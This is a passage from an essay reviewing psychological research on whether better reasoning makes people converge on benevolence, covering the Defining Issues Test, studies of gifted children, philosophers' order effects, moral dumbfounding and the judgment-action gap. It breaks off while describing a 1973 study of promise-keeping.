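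The easier task also changes what a high score means. A participant who picks a good consideration from a list may not have been able to think of it alone, and the ranking doesn't directly measure what the participant would do in Heinz's place. The test also requires the reading ability of a 12-year-old. Rest and colleagues note that children of that age can already identify other people's interests and empathize with the characters in a story. Whatever first makes children care about other people therefore happens before they can take the DIT.

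## Intelligence, education and moral reasoning scores

The argument's first step is that greater reasoning capacity leads to better moral reasoning, and there are good reasons to expect this. To judge a complicated case, a person has to pick out the relevant facts, keep several people's perspectives in mind, predict the consequences of each choice and work out which norms apply. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) point out in *Individual Differences in Moral Development* that these tasks depend on processing information, which more intelligent people do more efficiently.

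Much of the evidence comes from the DIT, which gives good readers an advantage regardless of how well they reason about morality. If intelligent people score higher, they may understand moral problems better, or the DIT may partly measure intelligence.

### Does the DIT measure more than verbal ability?

In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) reported two independent studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. The adolescents scored higher on the DIT than both peers of average ability and college freshmen four to five years older.

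The comparison with the freshmen is a problem for the view that the DIT measures moral growth as Kohlberg understood it, because the freshmen had spent several more years arguing and settling things with other people. Sanders and her colleagues found that verbal ability accounted for the gifted group's lead, and that none of the other psychological variables they examined did. They called the DIT "simply another way of measuring verbal ability" (quoted in Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2019, *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*). They advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to give participants a verbal test as well.

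Stephen Thoma, Darcia Narvaez, James Rest and Pitt Derryberry replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. Their case depends on whether DIT scores predict anything that scores on a purely verbal test would not. Rest and colleagues report that after researchers allow for verbal ability or general intelligence, DIT scores still help to predict such things as people's level of education, how much they gain from moral teaching and their opinions on public policy. Thoma's group also objected that Sanders had judged the DIT partly against non-cognitive traits, which a test of moral thinking need not track. In 2009, Thoma, Derryberry and Narvaez argued that DIT scores reflect a latent variable (an underlying trait that researchers infer from the pattern of people's answers) distinct from verbal ability.

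The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Verbal ability could explain why gifted adolescents do so well on the DIT even if the DIT also measures something else. Sanders used verbal ability to explain one gap between groups, at the top of the ability range. Thoma's group examined many other differences between people and found that verbal ability did not account for them.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a DIT score reflects moral understanding and how much reflects verbal skill, and neither side's method can fully separate the two. If a large vocabulary and a good grasp of complex sentences help people understand moral arguments, then a researcher who statistically removes the contribution of verbal ability also removes a real effect of reasoning capacity on moral reasoning, which is the effect that the first link predicts. But if the researcher leaves verbal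 ability in, some of the correlation will come merely from ease of reading. It would help if more of the DIT's defense came from people who were not involved in developing it.

Some overlap between DIT scores and intelligence helps the convergence claim, because the claim's first link would be doubtful if the two were unconnected. Thoma has argued that a test of moral thinking should correlate with other cognitive tests, but not so strongly that it measures the same thing.

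Corcoran and colleagues combined the results of studies that compared DIT scores with academic ability. Across 6,992 people, they found a modest average effect of +0.24. Academic ability is a rough measure of reasoning capacity, since grades also depend on motivation, parents and friends.

Results vary a good deal between studies. Several found that students with better grades scored higher on the DIT, but Cooper and Schwartz (2007) found no significant relationship. Marx and colleagues (2007) found none with verbal ability, which counts against the idea that the DIT is really a test of verbal ability. Tirri and Pehkonen (2002) measured intelligence with Raven's test, in which people complete patterns of figures, and found that it did not predict moral reasoning. Some null results may be due to samples made up entirely of college students or gifted teenagers. Ability varies less in these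 groups than in the population, which tends to shrink any correlation with it.

### What education adds

Education has a much stronger relationship with DIT scores than academic ability does. Rest and colleagues report that level of education accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in large composite samples of thousands of people, whose education ranged from junior high school to a doctorate. That corresponds to correlations of about .55 to .71, far above what is usual in psychology. The correlations are this large partly because the samples were so varied. A sample that includes both young teenagers and people with doctorates will show a large effect of almost anything that changes between 13 and 30. A sample of only college seniors would show hardly any effect of education level, because they all have about the same amount.

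Age alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Rest and colleagues also sorted people into six types by which of the three moral schemas they relied on most and how far it dominated the others. These types, ordered from least to most advanced, correlated in the .50s with education and in the .40s with age.

Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. In a review of a dozen such studies, with 755 students, DIT scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college. A gain of that size would put the average senior ahead of nearly four out of five freshmen. Rest and colleagues call the increase one of the most dramatic changes that researchers have measured in college students.

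There are at least three explanations for these findings, and they have different implications for the first link.

**Schooling may improve moral reasoning.** Students meet unfamiliar views, have to defend their own and learn how institutions work. The best evidence for a causal effect comes from courses designed to teach moral reasoning, because researchers can compare people who took them with people who didn't. In a review of more than 50 such studies, participants who discussed moral dilemmas gained 0.41 standard deviations, against 0.09 in the comparison groups, so growing a little older and retaking the test do not explain most of the improvement. This moderate effect would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

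**Schooling may select people who already reason well.** People who earn doctorates tend to have high verbal ability and would probably have scored well at 18. This could explain much of the difference between people with more and less education. It can't easily explain why the *same* students score higher after four years, though people who go to college may be those whose scores would have risen anyway. A ten-year study found significant gains both in people who attended college and in those who didn't, so some of the 0.80 gain would probably have occurred without college.

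**Schooling may teach the expected vocabulary.** A student who takes a political theory course gets used to phrases about rights and social cooperation, and people score higher on the DIT when they pick out considerations of that kind. The test's meaningless items don't detect someone who has learned which meaningful considerations educated people admire. Discussing dilemmas in class also gives students good practice for the test, which is made up of dilemmas.

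High scorers are also better at recalling and reconstructing postconventional arguments, so they know more than the arguments' key words. But remembering an argument is a verbal skill, so Sanders's objection applies to this evidence too.

Figures for the relationship between moral reasoning and education may be somewhat too high when they are based on the newer N2 score, because researchers chose that formula partly for its relationship with education. Rest, Thoma and Narvaez introduced N2 in a 1997 article, after using the P score for over 20 years and looking for something better throughout. They chose N2 because it gave the strongest results on seven criteria of validity, including how well the test distinguishes people with different levels of education and how much scores rise after moral teaching. The relationship with education also appears with the older P score, so the choice of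 formula did not create it.

### Capacity and what people learn with it

In *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a historical review, Fair and Fasko (2025) describe one way intelligence and education could both matter. They draw on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who uses "intelligence" only for the abilities that intelligence tests measure and "mindware" for the rules and methods that people learn and use to think.

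Their example of mindware comes from medicine. Suppose a test for a disease detects 99 percent of the people who have it and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of those who don't. If 2 people in 10,000 have the disease, testing 10,000 people will produce about 2 correct positives and 500 false alarms, so Henry, who tests positive, has about a 1 in 250 chance of being ill. Most people conclude that he is very likely ill. An average medical student who has learned about base rates may get this right, while an intelligent person who has never heard of them probably won't.

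Fair and Fasko think that moral principles could work the same way. They cite the psychologist Andrew Shtulman, who argues that children have to learn that bad outcomes do not always come from wrongdoing, that things are not always as they ought to be, and that an equal division is not always a fair one. In his view, children's moral imagination starts out narrow and self-interested, and may stay that way if nobody teaches them.

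If this is right, education should predict DIT scores better than intelligence does, because intelligence makes people quicker to learn moral principles, but they still need to come across them. This version of the first link is less encouraging than Kohlberg's, since what people learn depends on what others teach. Fair and Fasko note that mindware can be faulty as well as missing. A quick learner raised by people who teach that outsiders don't matter will presumably learn that quickly too.

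Some evidence also suggests that a good general ability to learn is not enough for moral development. Fair and Fasko quote research on children who suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never acquired social conventions and moral rules, and their behavior included shoplifting and sexual aggression. Such cases are very rare, and it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether someone failed to understand a rule or understood it and didn't care.

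### The studies of gifted children

Researchers have claimed since at least the 1940s that bright children are morally advanced. Fair and Fasko begin their history with a 1941 paper by Albert Wiggam, who thought science had established that "as man evolves in intelligence the higher he becomes in moral character". He relied heavily on the psychologist Lewis Terman's studies of children with IQs of 140 or more. Terman had given the children tests of moral character, but Wiggam did not name the tests or report their reliability.

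Most later studies also found that gifted children are ahead in moral reasoning. Howard-Hamilton and Franks (1995) found that gifted high school students scored close to college students, much as Sanders did. Chovan and Freeman (1993) found more advanced moral reasoning among gifted children than among children of average ability. Derryberry and colleagues (2005) found that gifted adolescents scored higher on moral judgment than a comparison group, and that intelligence predicted scores within each group. The within-group result is more valuable than the difference between the groups, because gifted and ordinary students usually differ in family background and schooling as well as intelligence.

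In a 1950s study that Fair and Fasko describe, researchers interviewed children about moral questions such as what rules mean. Highly intelligent children did better than children of the same age with average intelligence, but on two of the four measures, older children of average intelligence did better than younger children of high intelligence. Sanders found the opposite with the DIT, where ability mattered more than a four- or five-year age difference. The discrepancy could come from the children's ages or the way the questions were asked, but we would also expect it if DIT scores depend unusually heavily on verbal ability.

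In another study, American middle-school students with high academic ability tended to score higher on the DIT than other students, but their ability did not consistently predict their scores. Researchers who studied gifted Finnish students, including academic olympiad competitors, concluded that high intellectual ability does not predict mature moral judgment. Both findings fit Kohlberg's view that logical ability is necessary but not sufficient for the higher stages.

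Fair and Fasko complain mainly that researchers equate giftedness with intelligence. A child may enter a gifted program because of high grades, musical talent or a teacher's recommendation, and many studies did not measure intelligence. Beißert and Hasselhorn add that teachers' recommendations depend partly on a child's family background and on traits such as conscientiousness. This is a serious flaw for research on morality, because if teachers nominate polite, hard-working children from educated homes, those children may well give more mature answers to moral questions, whatever their IQs.

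Samples were also often small or unusual. All 100 participants in one study came from a single Jewish parochial school. The study of middle-school students recruited from a private preparatory school and a suburban public school, and its author admitted that the sample seemed highly selected. Later research has similar faults. Sastre-Riba and Cámara-Pastor compared 21 Spanish children of high ability, aged 8 to 10, with 23 typical children, and reported that the high-ability group had greater ethical sensitivity. They relied on a professional's judgment to identify the high-ability children, without saying what kind of professional, and used no standard intelligence test. Their measure was a questionnaire about human rights and civil liberties, so it may have recorded the children's opinions more than their reasoning.

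### Younger children and everyday wrongs

Beißert and Hasselhorn designed their study to avoid some of these faults. They tested 129 German children between the ages of 6 years 4 months and 8 years 10 months. About half came from programs for gifted children and half from ordinary primary schools. Every child took the same intelligence test, which used only figures so that children with better language skills would have no advantage. IQs ranged from 82 to 145.

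Each child heard four picture stories, in which a child refuses to share with someone in need, steals another child's candy, hides someone's property or picks on someone. The interviewer asked whether the act was okay and why, then how the child being interviewed would feel after doing the same thing, and why. The researchers classified reasons such as "It would hurt him" as moral, "the teacher would be angry" as concerned with punishment, and "I love candy" as selfish.

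All 129 children said that all four acts were wrong, but their feelings varied. About a quarter said they would feel rather good or very good after hiding someone's property. Intelligence did not explain these differences. Its correlations with giving moral reasons for why the act was wrong ranged from −.12 to .10 across the four stories. The researchers also combined the children's feelings and reasons into scores for moral motivation and guilt, which correlated with intelligence at .04 and −.03 respectively. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

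This is good evidence against a strong relationship at that age, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. With about 125 children, an observed correlation of .04 is compatible with a true value from about −.14 to .21. Bright children also had little chance to stand out on the question about why the act was wrong, because between 77 and 89 percent of the reasons given were moral. The scores for motivation and guilt had more room to vary, so their near-zero correlations are more convincing. Fair and Fasko object that the intelligence test covered only one part of intelligence, inductive reasoning, which is the ability to find rules and patterns. They also wonder whether interviewing some children at home and others at school affected the answers.

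The result is compatible with the studies of gifted adolescents because the two kinds of research measured different things. In the DIT, respectable principles conflict, and participants have to recognize which considerations matter most. In the picture stories, a child wants something that a simple rule forbids, so there is little to work out, but the children in the study had to supply their own reasons and imagine their own feelings. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that the DIT measures something closer to philosophizing about moral problems, which would depend more on intellect. Their intelligence test also left out verbal ability, which Sanders thought explained high DIT scores, and they accept that moral reasoning may depend more on verbal intelligence than on the kind they tested.

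They also propose that a child may need some minimum of intelligence to follow the stories and see who gets hurt, but that extra intelligence beyond this threshold may make no difference. They couldn't test this well, because their sample included few children of below-average intelligence. If they are right, the threshold should be higher for a problem like Heinz's, because seeing everything at stake takes more thought. Extra intelligence would then help with hard moral problems even at levels where it no longer helps with easy ones.

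### How much of the first link holds up

The evidence supports a moderate relationship between reasoning capacity and the ability to recognize good moral arguments, at least among adolescents and adults. The relationship may be weaker than that, because the average effect for academic ability is modest, the studies with the largest differences compared unusual groups, and reading skill probably accounts for some unknown part of every DIT correlation. Some relationship probably remains after allowing for these problems, since Derryberry found it within groups as well as between them, and people with high DIT scores do understand moral arguments better.

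The tie seems weak or absent when the question is whether to steal another child's candy. Most of the harm people do to those around them is more like stealing candy than like Heinz's dilemma, so the first link is weakest for ordinary kindness.

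## Whether advanced reasoners agree on what is right

Even if people who reason better also recognize better moral arguments, the convergence claim still needs those people to agree with one another, and to agree on benevolence in particular. Postconventional thinkers seem the natural group to check because, in Kohlberg's account, they judge their society's rules instead of taking them for granted. But the definition of the postconventional level guarantees some agreement among them, and that agreement can't count as evidence that reasoning leads people to agree.

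### What high scorers share by definition

Rest and colleagues defined postconventional thinking so that nearly all modern moral philosophers would qualify. They list Rawls, Nozick (a libertarian), Michael Walzer (a communitarian) and Michael Sandel (whom they class as a conservative). These four would disagree about many practical questions, such as whether people may sell a kidney. Nozick holds that people own themselves, which suggests that a competent adult may sell one. Sandel objects that such a market would prey on the poor and encourage people to see bodies as collections of spare parts. Walzer thinks that how a community should distribute a good depends on what the good means to its members, so the answer may vary between communities. All four count as postconventional because the label describes how a person justifies a conclusion and rules out few conclusions.

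The definition of postconventional thinking rules out some moral views. A postconventional thinker must be able to show the people affected that an act does not serve his own interests at their expense. Nietzsche fails this requirement, and so would any reasoner, however brilliant, who concluded that the strong owe the weak nothing. If everyone at the top level accepts some duty to consider others, that is because the definition excludes anyone who does not.

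Kohlberg tried harder than Rest to separate the form of moral reasoning from its content. He spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system in which scorers work through four tiers, holding some aspect of the content constant at each, until they reach a very abstract description of the reasoning. He thought Rest's DIT hopelessly mixed up the two, but critics doubted that his own system kept them apart. Nisan and Koriat (1989) point out in *Moral reasoning and moral choice* that several studies had found that people at higher stages also made different moral decisions and held different political attitudes. Some psychologists concluded that better reasoning leads to different choices, while others concluded that Kohlberg's scorers were giving higher scores for certain choices.

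The history of the DIT gives some grounds for the same suspicion. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, researchers noticed early on that professionals in philosophy and political science scored highest, and Rest used this group to anchor the upper end of the scale. Later studies showed that these experts also largely agreed about what to do in the dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to report an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary life since. In another, a doctor must decide whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. Researchers can now count how often a person's choices match the experts', a measure they call "Humanitarian/Liberalism".

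This is real agreement about which action to take, and the DIT's scoring doesn't require it, since people earn points for the considerations they pick and none for the action they recommend. But besides being skilled at reasoning, the experts worked in neighboring academic fields, and the name of the index suggests that they had similar politics too.

### Does the test measure political outlook?

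The psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues stated the political objection in 1983: "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, 1999). They had asked students to take the Defining Issues Test (DIT) twice, once as themselves and once as they imagined someone with different politics would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals.

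This result counts against the view that the DIT measures an ability, because people can't fake an ability they lack. If a conservative student can raise his score by imitating a radical, he presumably already understood the postconventional items but thought other considerations mattered more. A replication in a different political culture, with 75 politically active students and graduates, also supported Emler. So did an experiment in which accounting undergraduates answered once as themselves and once as an extreme liberal or an extreme conservative.

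Rest and colleagues accept that DIT scores typically correlated with political attitudes at .40 to .65 in the studies they reviewed, with liberals scoring higher. They argue that the DIT is especially sensitive to the move from the maintaining norms schema to the postconventional one, and that people who make this move stop supporting authority without question and start holding it to account, so liberal politics tends to suit them better. They compare moral judgment and politics to height and weight, which are correlated but distinct. They add that the left and the right each have crude and sophisticated versions, and that a postconventional thinker could object to the injustices of either.

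Narvaez and colleagues tested whether DIT scores measure anything beyond politics. They recruited members of two churches in the same neighborhood of Minneapolis–Saint Paul, one with a liberal reputation and one with a conservative one, and 96 people completed the study. The researchers measured participants' religious beliefs, political identity and DIT scores, then asked for their opinions on civil liberties, such as whether to ban books by people who had taken part in "un-American activities". The three measures together correlated with these opinions at .79, more strongly than any of them did alone.

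They took this to mean that moral judgment and ideology each contribute something. That may be right, but they measured political identity with a single question, on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. This is a rough measure, so the DIT could have improved the prediction just by picking up political differences that the question missed.

Later evidence is less favorable to Emler. Corcoran and colleagues combined 14 studies with 12,814 participants and found that conservatives scored only very slightly lower (average correlation −0.07). *Does moral reasoning represent sociomoral structure or political ideology?* reports that political attitudes, measured on ten scales, accounted for only a minor part of the differences in DIT scores in a representative sample of 2,520 Dutch adolescents and young adults.

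It isn't clear why these figures are so far below Rest's. Narvaez and colleagues describe his evidence as 37 *statistically significant* associations, and a review that leaves out the non-significant ones will make the typical correlation look larger than it is. A correlation of −0.07 is incompatible with the claim that moral reasoning and politics are the same thing, but the impersonation experiments still suggest that part of a person's score reflects which considerations he likes rather than which he can understand.

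The weaker figure makes the DIT more credible as a measure, but it doesn't support the convergence claim. If scores are almost unrelated to politics, high scorers are spread across the political spectrum and presumably disagree about abortion, taxes and crime as much as everyone else does. A close relationship would mean that high scorers agree about a good deal, but their shared politics may explain why.

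### What philosophers agree on

Professional moral philosophers offer a more direct test, since they have spent years on these questions and know the arguments on each side. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Most of the rest gave some other reply, such as that the question was unclear or that they were undecided.

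| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 |
| Should someone turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one? | Yes 63, no 13 |
| Should someone push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save the five? | No 56, yes 22 |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary cases? | Yes 82, no 13 |
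| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75, yes 18 |
| Capitalism or socialism? | Socialism 53, capitalism 30 |

The first row shows how philosophers split over moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. No theory has a majority, even though these figures include people who chose more than one. About a quarter of those who answered chose virtue ethics alone, and fewer chose either of the other two alone. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that their options often overlapped and left out other views, so the survey probably makes philosophers look a little more divided than they are.

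People can disagree about moral theory and still agree about what to do. All three schools condemn torturing someone for fun. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics reach the same conclusions. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He had earlier pointed out that very few people have ever worked full-time on non-religious ethics, so it would be early to expect agreement.

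The answers on abortion and capital punishment give this hope some support. But educated people with left-leaning politics also tend to agree on these questions, and most of those who answered preferred socialism to capitalism. The survey can't show whether philosophers agree because of the arguments or because of the politics common in their profession. They also don't seem to be converging quickly. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, and most views had gained or lost less than two percentage points. They say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

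### The order in which philosophers read the cases

A philosopher's verdict can also depend on things that nobody would offer as a reason. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some of the scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Many people use the doctrine to explain why someone may divert the trolley but may not push the man.

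The order of the cases influenced all the groups to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This second result is more worrying, because principles are supposed to correct unreliable reactions to cases. Someone who judges two cases alike, partly because of which one came first, may then reject the principle that distinguishes them and think they have been consistent.

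To test whether the philosophers had answered carelessly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways to describe it. They also added a version of a well-known problem in which officials must choose between two responses to a deadly disease. People tend to prefer the safe option when they read how many people will be saved, and the gamble when they read how many will die, although the outcomes are the same. Philosophers were as susceptible to wording and order as other academics, and the delay didn't help. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that the effects of order persisted even when the researchers accounted for self-reported expertise and familiarity with the cases.

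These experiments make it risky to assume that the majority view among experts on a hard case is what reason requires. They don't show that experts lack stable moral convictions, because they used puzzles that philosophers invented to be hard, and reordering the cases would persuade few people that torture for fun is acceptable.

### Whether thinking longer changes the verdict

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether deliberation makes judgments more stable, but it might also move them all in the same direction. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that quick, effortless thinking tends to produce judgments about rights and duties, such as that it is wrong to push the man, while slow, effortful thinking tends to produce impartial calculations of costs and benefits. If he is right, people who think more will come closer to one ethical view, in which everyone's welfare counts equally.

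Researchers have tested this many times. They encourage careful thought by telling participants to take their time, or hinder it by rushing them, keeping them awake the night before, or having them memorize a pattern of dots while they decide. Pooled results from 68 such studies, with 14,003 participants, show an average shift of 0.06 standard deviations toward the cost-benefit answer (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

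Even this may be too high, because small studies whose results contradict Greene are suspiciously rare. One standard correction for the missing studies lowers the average to −0.02. But the effect was 0.11 in studies that confirmed their method had changed how people were thinking, so this evidence supports at most a slight tendency.

The experiments tested only a few minutes of extra thought, so they can't rule out that years of reflection change minds. They are also a flawed test of convergence on benevolence, because willingness to push the man is a poor sign of concern for everyone's welfare. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found in 2011 that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Even a large effect of deliberation would therefore have shown that people who think harder agree more, but not that they agree on benevolence.

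### Reasoning in defense of a verdict

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral judgment through a fast intuition and only then look for reasons, which would explain why deliberation changes so little. He compared the reasoner to a lawyer defending a client, whereas Kohlberg had imagined someone more like a judge.

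Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When they try to explain why, they mention birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out. Many then say they can't explain why but still know it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. If these reasons had produced the judgment, people should have given it up once the reasons were ruled out.

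On this view, greater reasoning ability might make people better advocates for whatever they already believe. Haidt cites research by David Perkins and colleagues, who asked people to write down arguments on both sides of a public issue. Those with higher IQs came up with more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other. If people who reasoned like this became much cleverer, they would disagree as much as before and be harder to persuade.

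In Haidt's model, people often change their minds when someone else's argument triggers a new intuition. They can also reason their way to an unwelcome view on their own, but Haidt thought this was rare outside philosophy, where people learn to follow an argument even to a disturbing conclusion.

Critics who give reasoning a larger role reply that Haidt chose an unusual case. Pizarro and Paul Bloom pointed out in 2003 that people agonize over real decisions, such as whether to have an abortion or how to care for an elderly parent, and that past reasoning can shape present intuitions. Someone who became a vegetarian after reading an argument may now feel disgust at a steak, a fast and automatic reaction that came from reasoning. Turiel's finding that small children treat hitting differently from breaking a dress code also suggests that quick judgments can follow sensible distinctions.

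The evidence for moral dumbfounding has weakened as well. In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants didn't believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. People who condemn an act because they think it is risky are not dumbfounded, even if an interviewer has told them to ignore the risk. Joseph Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defense of Julie and Mark. When participants had to think for two minutes before answering, those given the strong argument were more accepting of what the pair did than those given the weak one. When they answered at once, the quality of the argument made no difference.

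That last result supports the view that people respond to reasons. It also fits with the small average effect in the deliberation experiments, because most of them gave participants extra time but no new argument. People seem to change their minds more readily when they hear a good argument from someone else, so their conclusions depend partly on whom they listen to.

### The argument from moral progress

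An hour in a laboratory may be too short for people's moral views to converge. The strongest evidence for convergence comes from history, where arguments have had centuries to circulate.

Singer's account of the expanding circle describes how reasoning could lead people toward benevolence. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to each other, and they can't persuade others by saying "it's good for me," so they learn to offer reasons that others could accept. Once someone has conceded that his own interests count for no more than his neighbor's, he can ask why the interests of people in the next valley should count for less, and he will struggle to find an answer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may carry people further than they meant to go.

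The mechanism is plausible, but logic alone doesn't determine whether it makes people more or less benevolent. A man who notices that he treats neighbors and strangers differently can become consistent by caring more about strangers, or by deciding that he never owed his neighbors anything and had only said he did because it was useful.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker reports that homicide rates in Western Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and that governments abolished slavery and judicial torture. He uses Singer's escalator to explain part of this, arguing that people who think abstractly can see a cycle of revenge as a problem to solve. Reason is only one of the five causes he gives. The others are trade, governments strong enough to punish violence, the growing influence of women, and wider contact with other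 people through travel and reading.

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer based an argument about moral truth on this kind of history. He observes that over the past few centuries, societies around the world have moved toward liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Changes on matters as different as slavery, dueling, votes for women and colonial rule all fit this outlook. Huemer argues that the best explanation for the trend is that the outlook is correct. In his account, some people who are a little less biased than those around them see that a practice is wrong and persuade others, so the next generation starts from a better position.

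Many societies have moved in the same direction on many moral questions. Random drift would not produce that pattern, and one possible explanation is that people are gradually discovering the truth. This is a much better argument than a list of things that have improved.

### Other explanations for the same history

Economics is another possible explanation. The historian Ian Morris argues that a society's values follow from how it gets its energy. He describes foragers as fairly egalitarian. Farming societies needed hierarchy and forced labor, and their members mostly came to accept both. Industrial societies do better with mobile, educated workers who can deal with strangers, and their members came to value equality. If he is right, people had something like equality, gave it up when they took to farming, and returned to it when they had coal and oil, rather than slowly discovering it over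 the course of history.

Power could also explain much of the pattern. Workers, women and colonized peoples organized, which made them harder to ignore. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by force. Later generations grew up with the new arrangements and thought them obviously right, much as most Mormons came to disapprove of polygamy.

The number of societies that changed is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because they did not change independently. European empires and later the United States spread their laws and schools over much of the world, and governments copied one another's constitutions. If a hundred countries adopt a principle from the same source, their agreement is closer to a single piece of evidence than to a hundred separate ones.

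The timing is a problem for Pinker's claim that rising intelligence helped reduce violence. Most of the fall in European homicide came before the IQ gains that he and Shermer rely on, which began in the twentieth century. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while IQ scores kept rising. Pinker attributes that increase to cultural changes in the 1960s. He may be right, but that would mean other forces can easily outweigh whatever better reasoning contributes.

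None of this proves Huemer wrong, since people may discover moral truths and also have economic reasons to accept them. Some supporters of abolition did give up money because of abolitionists' arguments. Looking at a group that can't organize, trade or fight back helps tell the explanations apart. If reasoning expands moral concern, people should treat that group better as they learn to reason well, but if moral concern expands mainly when outsiders gain power, the group should remain excluded.

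### How children and adults weigh animals

Animals are such a group, and Singer has argued since the 1970s that consistent reasoners would include them. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021) compared how children and adults weigh animals' lives against human lives. In two preregistered studies with 622 participants in total, they asked children aged 5 to 9 and adults to choose between saving some number of people and some number of dogs or pigs.

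Children favored humans over animals much less than adults did. They often chose to save several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults would save one person over even a hundred dogs or pigs. The researchers concluded that the belief that humans matter far more than animals appears late in development and is probably learned from other people.

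Adults reason better than six-year-olds, so on this question the moral circle seems to shrink as reasoning improves. A defender of convergence could reply that the adults are right, because people have richer lives than pigs and others depend on them, and that small children may be thinking mainly of pets they love. That is fair, but anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea that growing up means caring about more and more kinds of creature. The study compared different people at one point in time and did not measure their reasoning, so it can't show that better reasoning caused the difference. It does show that adults can see a moral change they went through as maturity even when it consisted of learning to exclude someone.

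The people who know the arguments best do not agree either. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, and about 45 percent thought it wrong to eat meat. That is probably far more than in the general public, which suggests that arguments like Singer's persuade some of those who study them. Among specialists in normative ethics, the figure was only slightly higher, at 49 percent.

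## How well moral reasoning predicts behavior

Some philosophers who think eating meat is wrong eat it anyway. Psychologists call the difference between what people judge right and what they do the judgment-action gap, and it can be very large. In *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018) mention a study in which nearly all participants said they had the environment in mind, but only 2 percent then picked up garbage lying near a trash can.

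The convergence claim holds only if this gap is small, because its third link is that people act on what they judge to be right. Few studies test that directly by asking people for their own judgment and then watching what they do. Most score people's reasoning about dilemmas such as Heinz's, then check whether those with higher scores behave in ways that the researchers consider good. But how well people behave doesn't show how closely they follow their own judgment. A woman who thinks she should give away half her income, but gives a tenth, does much more good than a man who thinks he owes strangers nothing and gives them nothing, even though he acts exactly as he judges and she falls far short.

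### Blasi's review

The psychologist Augusto Blasi (1980), in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, reviewed research on how moral reasoning relates to conduct. He described two opposing views, the first being that people act from needs and habits and their reasoning has little to do with what they do. In the second view, which Kohlberg shared, people act on their understanding of what is right.

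Blasi sorted the studies by the kind of conduct they measured. Studies of delinquency compared young offenders with other young people, and studies of honesty mostly gave people a chance to cheat. Studies of altruism measured sharing and helping, and studies of conformity measured whether people gave in to a group or an authority. In about three-quarters of all the studies, people with more advanced moral reasoning behaved better.

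He thought this supported the cognitive view, but with qualifications, because the evidence varied from one kind of conduct to another. The evidence was clearest that delinquents reason at lower stages than other young people, and that people at higher stages are better at keeping to their own opinion when others disagree. It was weaker for honesty and altruism. He found little to suggest that postconventional thinkers are better than others at resisting pressure to *act* against their moral judgment. This is awkward for Kohlberg's theory, since they ought to be the ones who refuse a bad order.

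A count of studies also can't show how strong a relationship is. A study counts as a success if its correlation is statistically significant, which depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the correlation.

### Conduct at each stage

*The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action* (Fraenkel, 1980) describes a study that Krebs and Rosenwald published in 1973. They recruited participants through an advertisement and gave each one a moral judgment interview. The investigator, a university student, also asked participants to fill out a questionnaire and mail it back in a stamped envelope she provided. She told them that she would probably fail her research course unless every questionnaire arrived within a week, but that she trusted them to send it. She paid them in advance and they would never have to see her again, so they had nothing to gain by keeping their word.

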